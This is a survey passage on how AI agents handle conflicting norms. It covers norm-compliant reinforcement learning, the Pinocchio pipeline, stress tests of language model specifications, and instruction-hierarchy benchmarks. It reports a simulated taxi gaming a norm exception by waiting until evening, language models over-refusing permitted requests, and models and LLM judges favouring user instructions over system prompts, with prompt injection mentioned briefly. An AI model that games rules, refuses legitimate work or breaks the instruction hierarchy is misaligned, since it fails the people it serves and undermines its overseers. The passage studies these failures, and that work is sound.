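The two ways of combining points and violations gave identical results. Penalties alone left about one violation in every seven games, while the supervisor alone prevented violations but ruined the agent's play. Using both worked better than using either alone. Neufeld compared this to a car whose usual route crosses private land. A car that learned of the ban in training takes another road from the start, instead of finding out at the gate and having to turn back.

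The agent that learns from penalties handles unavoidable violations worse than the supervisor does. Every forbidden action has the same penalty, so the agent cannot tell a less serious violation from a more serious one. Suppose it ought to do *a*, and ought to do *b* if it fails to do *a*. It receives the same penalty for *b* as for some third action *c*, so the contrary-to-duty obligation to do *b* has no effect on what it learns.

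A different problem is that an agent isn't penalised for breaking a norm that loses to a higher-ranked one, even if the agent caused the conflict itself. The lack of a penalty seems right for someone who speeds because a dying child is in the car. But a care robot that promised secrecy to every patient, knowing that it would have to report their falls, would never learn to stop making such promises. Neufeld wanted to penalise the agent in such cases, which recalls Alan Donagan's point about conflicts that people bring on themselves.

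*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) addresses the first of these weaknesses with "violation counting", an algorithm that counts how many violations each action commits in each state. Breaking two norms therefore carries a larger penalty than breaking one. The method is meant to handle both norm conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations. A second algorithm builds a "normative filter" from the theorem prover's conclusions, so the prover no longer has to run at every step. But the count depends on how people have divided up the norms, and it treats serious and trivial norms alike unless the designer adds weights.

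*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) changed the logic of the Pac-Man supervisor, rebuilding it in answer set programming, where a solution may break a weak constraint but incurs a penalty. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted a method from safe reinforcement learning to minimise penalties for violations. Their case studies included contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with a time element.

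### The Pinocchio pipeline

In a 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz combined a learner of this kind with a model of how interested parties argue about norms. He compared the learner to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and the part that judges it to Jiminy Cricket, the puppet's conscience. The pipeline works as follows:

1. The designer supplies the norms, and an algorithm extracts their exceptions from records of behaviour.
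2. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has an "avatar", a model of the arguments it would raise about each norm.
3. A judge combines the avatars' arguments about a norm into a graph and works out whether the norm applies in the agent's current state.
4. If the agent has broken a norm that applies, it receives a penalty of −1.
5. Like Neufeld's agent, the learner keeps separate Q-values for reward and violations, and it puts avoiding violations first.

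For example, suppose a norm forbids an automated taxi from stopping on the road. The company's avatar objects that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, and the police avatar replies that there is a free parking space nearby. No argument attacks the reply, so it defeats the company's objection and the norm applies. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking does not settle whether a norm applies, the judge treats the norm as not applying, so deadlocks between stakeholders favour breaking it.

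The judge evaluates each norm separately and leaves conflicts between norms that both apply to the learner, which minimises the number of violations. All norms count equally by default, although the designer can add weights or an order of preference. On the evening of the fall, the care robot breaks one norm whether it reports or keeps quiet, so its ordinary reward decides between them. A robot rewarded for delivering meals quickly would probably keep quiet, because reporting takes time.

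Like the 2018 planner, the learner takes probabilities into account, but nobody has to supply them beforehand. If nobody has asked for privacy, driving to the nurses' station with a 5 per cent chance of an empty battery counts as 0.05 expected violations, while not reporting counts as 1, so the robot goes. However, the agent learns the penalties for violations by committing them, which is acceptable only in a simulation, and the probabilities there may differ from those in the actual building.

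Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid. The taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, it scored 77 points. The highest possible score without a violation was 79.

A second version removed the penalty for waiting before the taxi had a passenger. The taxi then reached the maximum score of 140.5 by waiting until evening to pick up the passenger, because one exception allowed it to speed in the evening if it had a passenger and was late. Alcaraz called this norm avoidance and devoted a chapter of the thesis to limiting it. The taxi broke no norm as written, but the company presumably did not mean to excuse delays that the taxi had caused. Arnold and Scheutz had warned about this kind of behavior, in which an agent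 follows the wording of a norm but not its intent.

In a third version, a simulated operator sometimes switched the speeding exception off, and the taxi adapted. In a fourth, Alcaraz let the taxi tolerate one expected violation, and it took a short cut across the pavement for a higher reward. The experiments show that the agent can learn norms with exceptions. They do not test how it chooses when it has to break a norm, because the taxi could do its job in all four versions without breaking any.

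### Principles that collide in written specifications

Developers of large language models write their norms in ordinary prose. Some publish a specification, which sets out principles for how a model should behave. People and programs then use these principles to judge the model's answers during training. The finished model has no priority relation or list of weights that anyone could inspect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work that whoever ranks the answers has to settle the conflicts that the specification leaves open.

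*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model has to favour one value over another. The researchers compared the models' answers with each other and checked them against a specification. Where the models disagreed strongly, answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The study attributed these problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous passages, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

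A developer who wants to check norms in advance needs a list of likely situations, which input/output logic does not supply. In this method, a program generates the situations, and disagreement between models shows the developer which ones to examine first. The developer does not need to specify that reporting a fall discloses it, as long as the models already make that connection.

Disagreement is only indirect evidence, though, since models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. *Mind the Gap* notes that problems also appeared among models trained on the same specification, so differences between makers cannot be the whole explanation. It is harder to rule out the opposite error, in which the test misses a conflict because every model settles it in the same arbitrary way.

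The study also found that different model families consistently favoured different values. Two care robots with the same rules but models from different makers might therefore respond differently to the same fall. Agents with different motives in the ANA and NBDI architectures could also differ in this way, but someone could read the numbers that caused the difference.

Some models also refused requests they should have accepted. A refusal resolves the conflict in a sense, but it can leave the person without help that either principle would have allowed.

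### Which instruction a model follows

Developers do give language models one explicit rule for conflicts, an order of authority known as the instruction hierarchy. Instructions in the system prompt, from the company that deploys the model, outrank the user's, which outrank any in the output of a tool, such as a web page the model has retrieved. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising this order. The hierarchy also serves as a defence against prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in material the model will read.

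The hierarchy is a form of lex superior and has the same limits. If the home's system prompt requires the robot to report falls and a patient asks it not to, then under the hierarchy the robot should report the fall. But the home also requires the robot to respect such requests. Since both requirements are in the system prompt, the hierarchy does not rank one above the other.

Tests suggest that models have not reliably followed the hierarchy even when it gives a clear answer. *IHEval* (2025) found that models did better when the higher-ranking instruction was stricter, and worse when the lower-ranking one was. If the home's prompt asks the robot to mention falls to the nurse and a patient demands absolute silence, the robot could obey the patient because the demand is worded more strictly, though strictness should not decide the matter in a system meant to rank instructions by source.

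A model can also appear to respect the hierarchy because it happens to prefer what the higher-ranking instruction requires. *Control Illusion: The Failure of Instruction Hierarchies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this. It first measured how well each model followed each instruction alone. It then put two conflicting instructions in the user's message, with equal rank, to see which the model favoured. Finally, it moved one of them to the system prompt. If a model chooses the same instruction wherever it appears, the instruction's rank has made no difference.

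*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) examined language, another influence that should be irrelevant. A patient's request, for example, should carry the same authority in any language. The paper's 78,894 test cases cover six languages and each pairing of system prompt, user and tool output. Every conflict has a control case without the lower-ranking instruction, which separates the effect of the conflict from the difficulty of the task. The paper reports that language affects whether models keep to the hierarchy.

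Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, including during training, and these judges can have the same fault. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), whose judges included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found that judges tended to prefer answers that obeyed the user and violated the system prompt. On conflicts taken from *IHEval*, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. These were short exchanges with at most three requirements, so complexity does not explain the result. Training a model on such verdicts would reward it for obeying the user over the system prompt when the two conflict.

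The figures from *IHEval* and *Control Illusion* date from early 2025, and the several generations of models released since may follow the hierarchy better. But the design of the tests limits what a good score would show. In the multilingual test, the lower-ranking instruction openly contradicts the higher-ranking one, so a model could pass and still fail to recognize that reporting a fall discloses it. Both tests also give the conflicting instructions to a single model, so they do not cover two robots instructed by separate institutions, where neither robot would see a contradiction in its own instructions.

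### Tracing a decision back to its reasons

Normative explosion is not a danger for any of these systems. Defeasible logic blocks it in the supervisors, and language models do not derive their answers from a set of axioms. The learners also always act, so a conflict no longer leaves an agent without a decision, but this can hide the lack of a reason for the decision. When the supervisor's scores are tied, or two options involve equally many violations, the agent follows a reward designed for another purpose.

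People can at least find out that this has happened, because the supervisor saves a report of the agent's position and possible actions whenever no action complies. The theorem prover's log also shows which rules applied and which were defeated. Neufeld and colleagues used such reports to identify the positions that trapped Pac-Man and to write a norm that kept him away from them. But if two defeasible rules conflicted and neither outranked the other, the supervisor would save no report, because it would classify both actions as permitted.

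Training an agent on penalties makes the reasons for its choices harder to recover. The theorem prover can still show that an action was forbidden, but the agent chooses between two forbidden actions using estimates learned over thousands of games. Alcaraz proposed removing the avatars after training, to protect the stakeholders' private information, and reconnecting them if the agent causes harm. An investigator could then see which norms applied at the time. To learn why the taxi preferred one violation to another, the investigator would have to compare its Q-values, which record its estimates for each action but not the reasons behind them.

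An investigator examining a language model's answer has the specification and the prompt, but no record of a rule that produced the answer. The model will usually give reasons if asked, but the investigator cannot check them against a priority relation, as he could with a defeasible logic. The shopping robot that Kasenberg and colleagues built could reveal a tie between two options, whereas a language model can give a fluent justification for either one, so its owner may never learn that his instructions didn't determine the choice.
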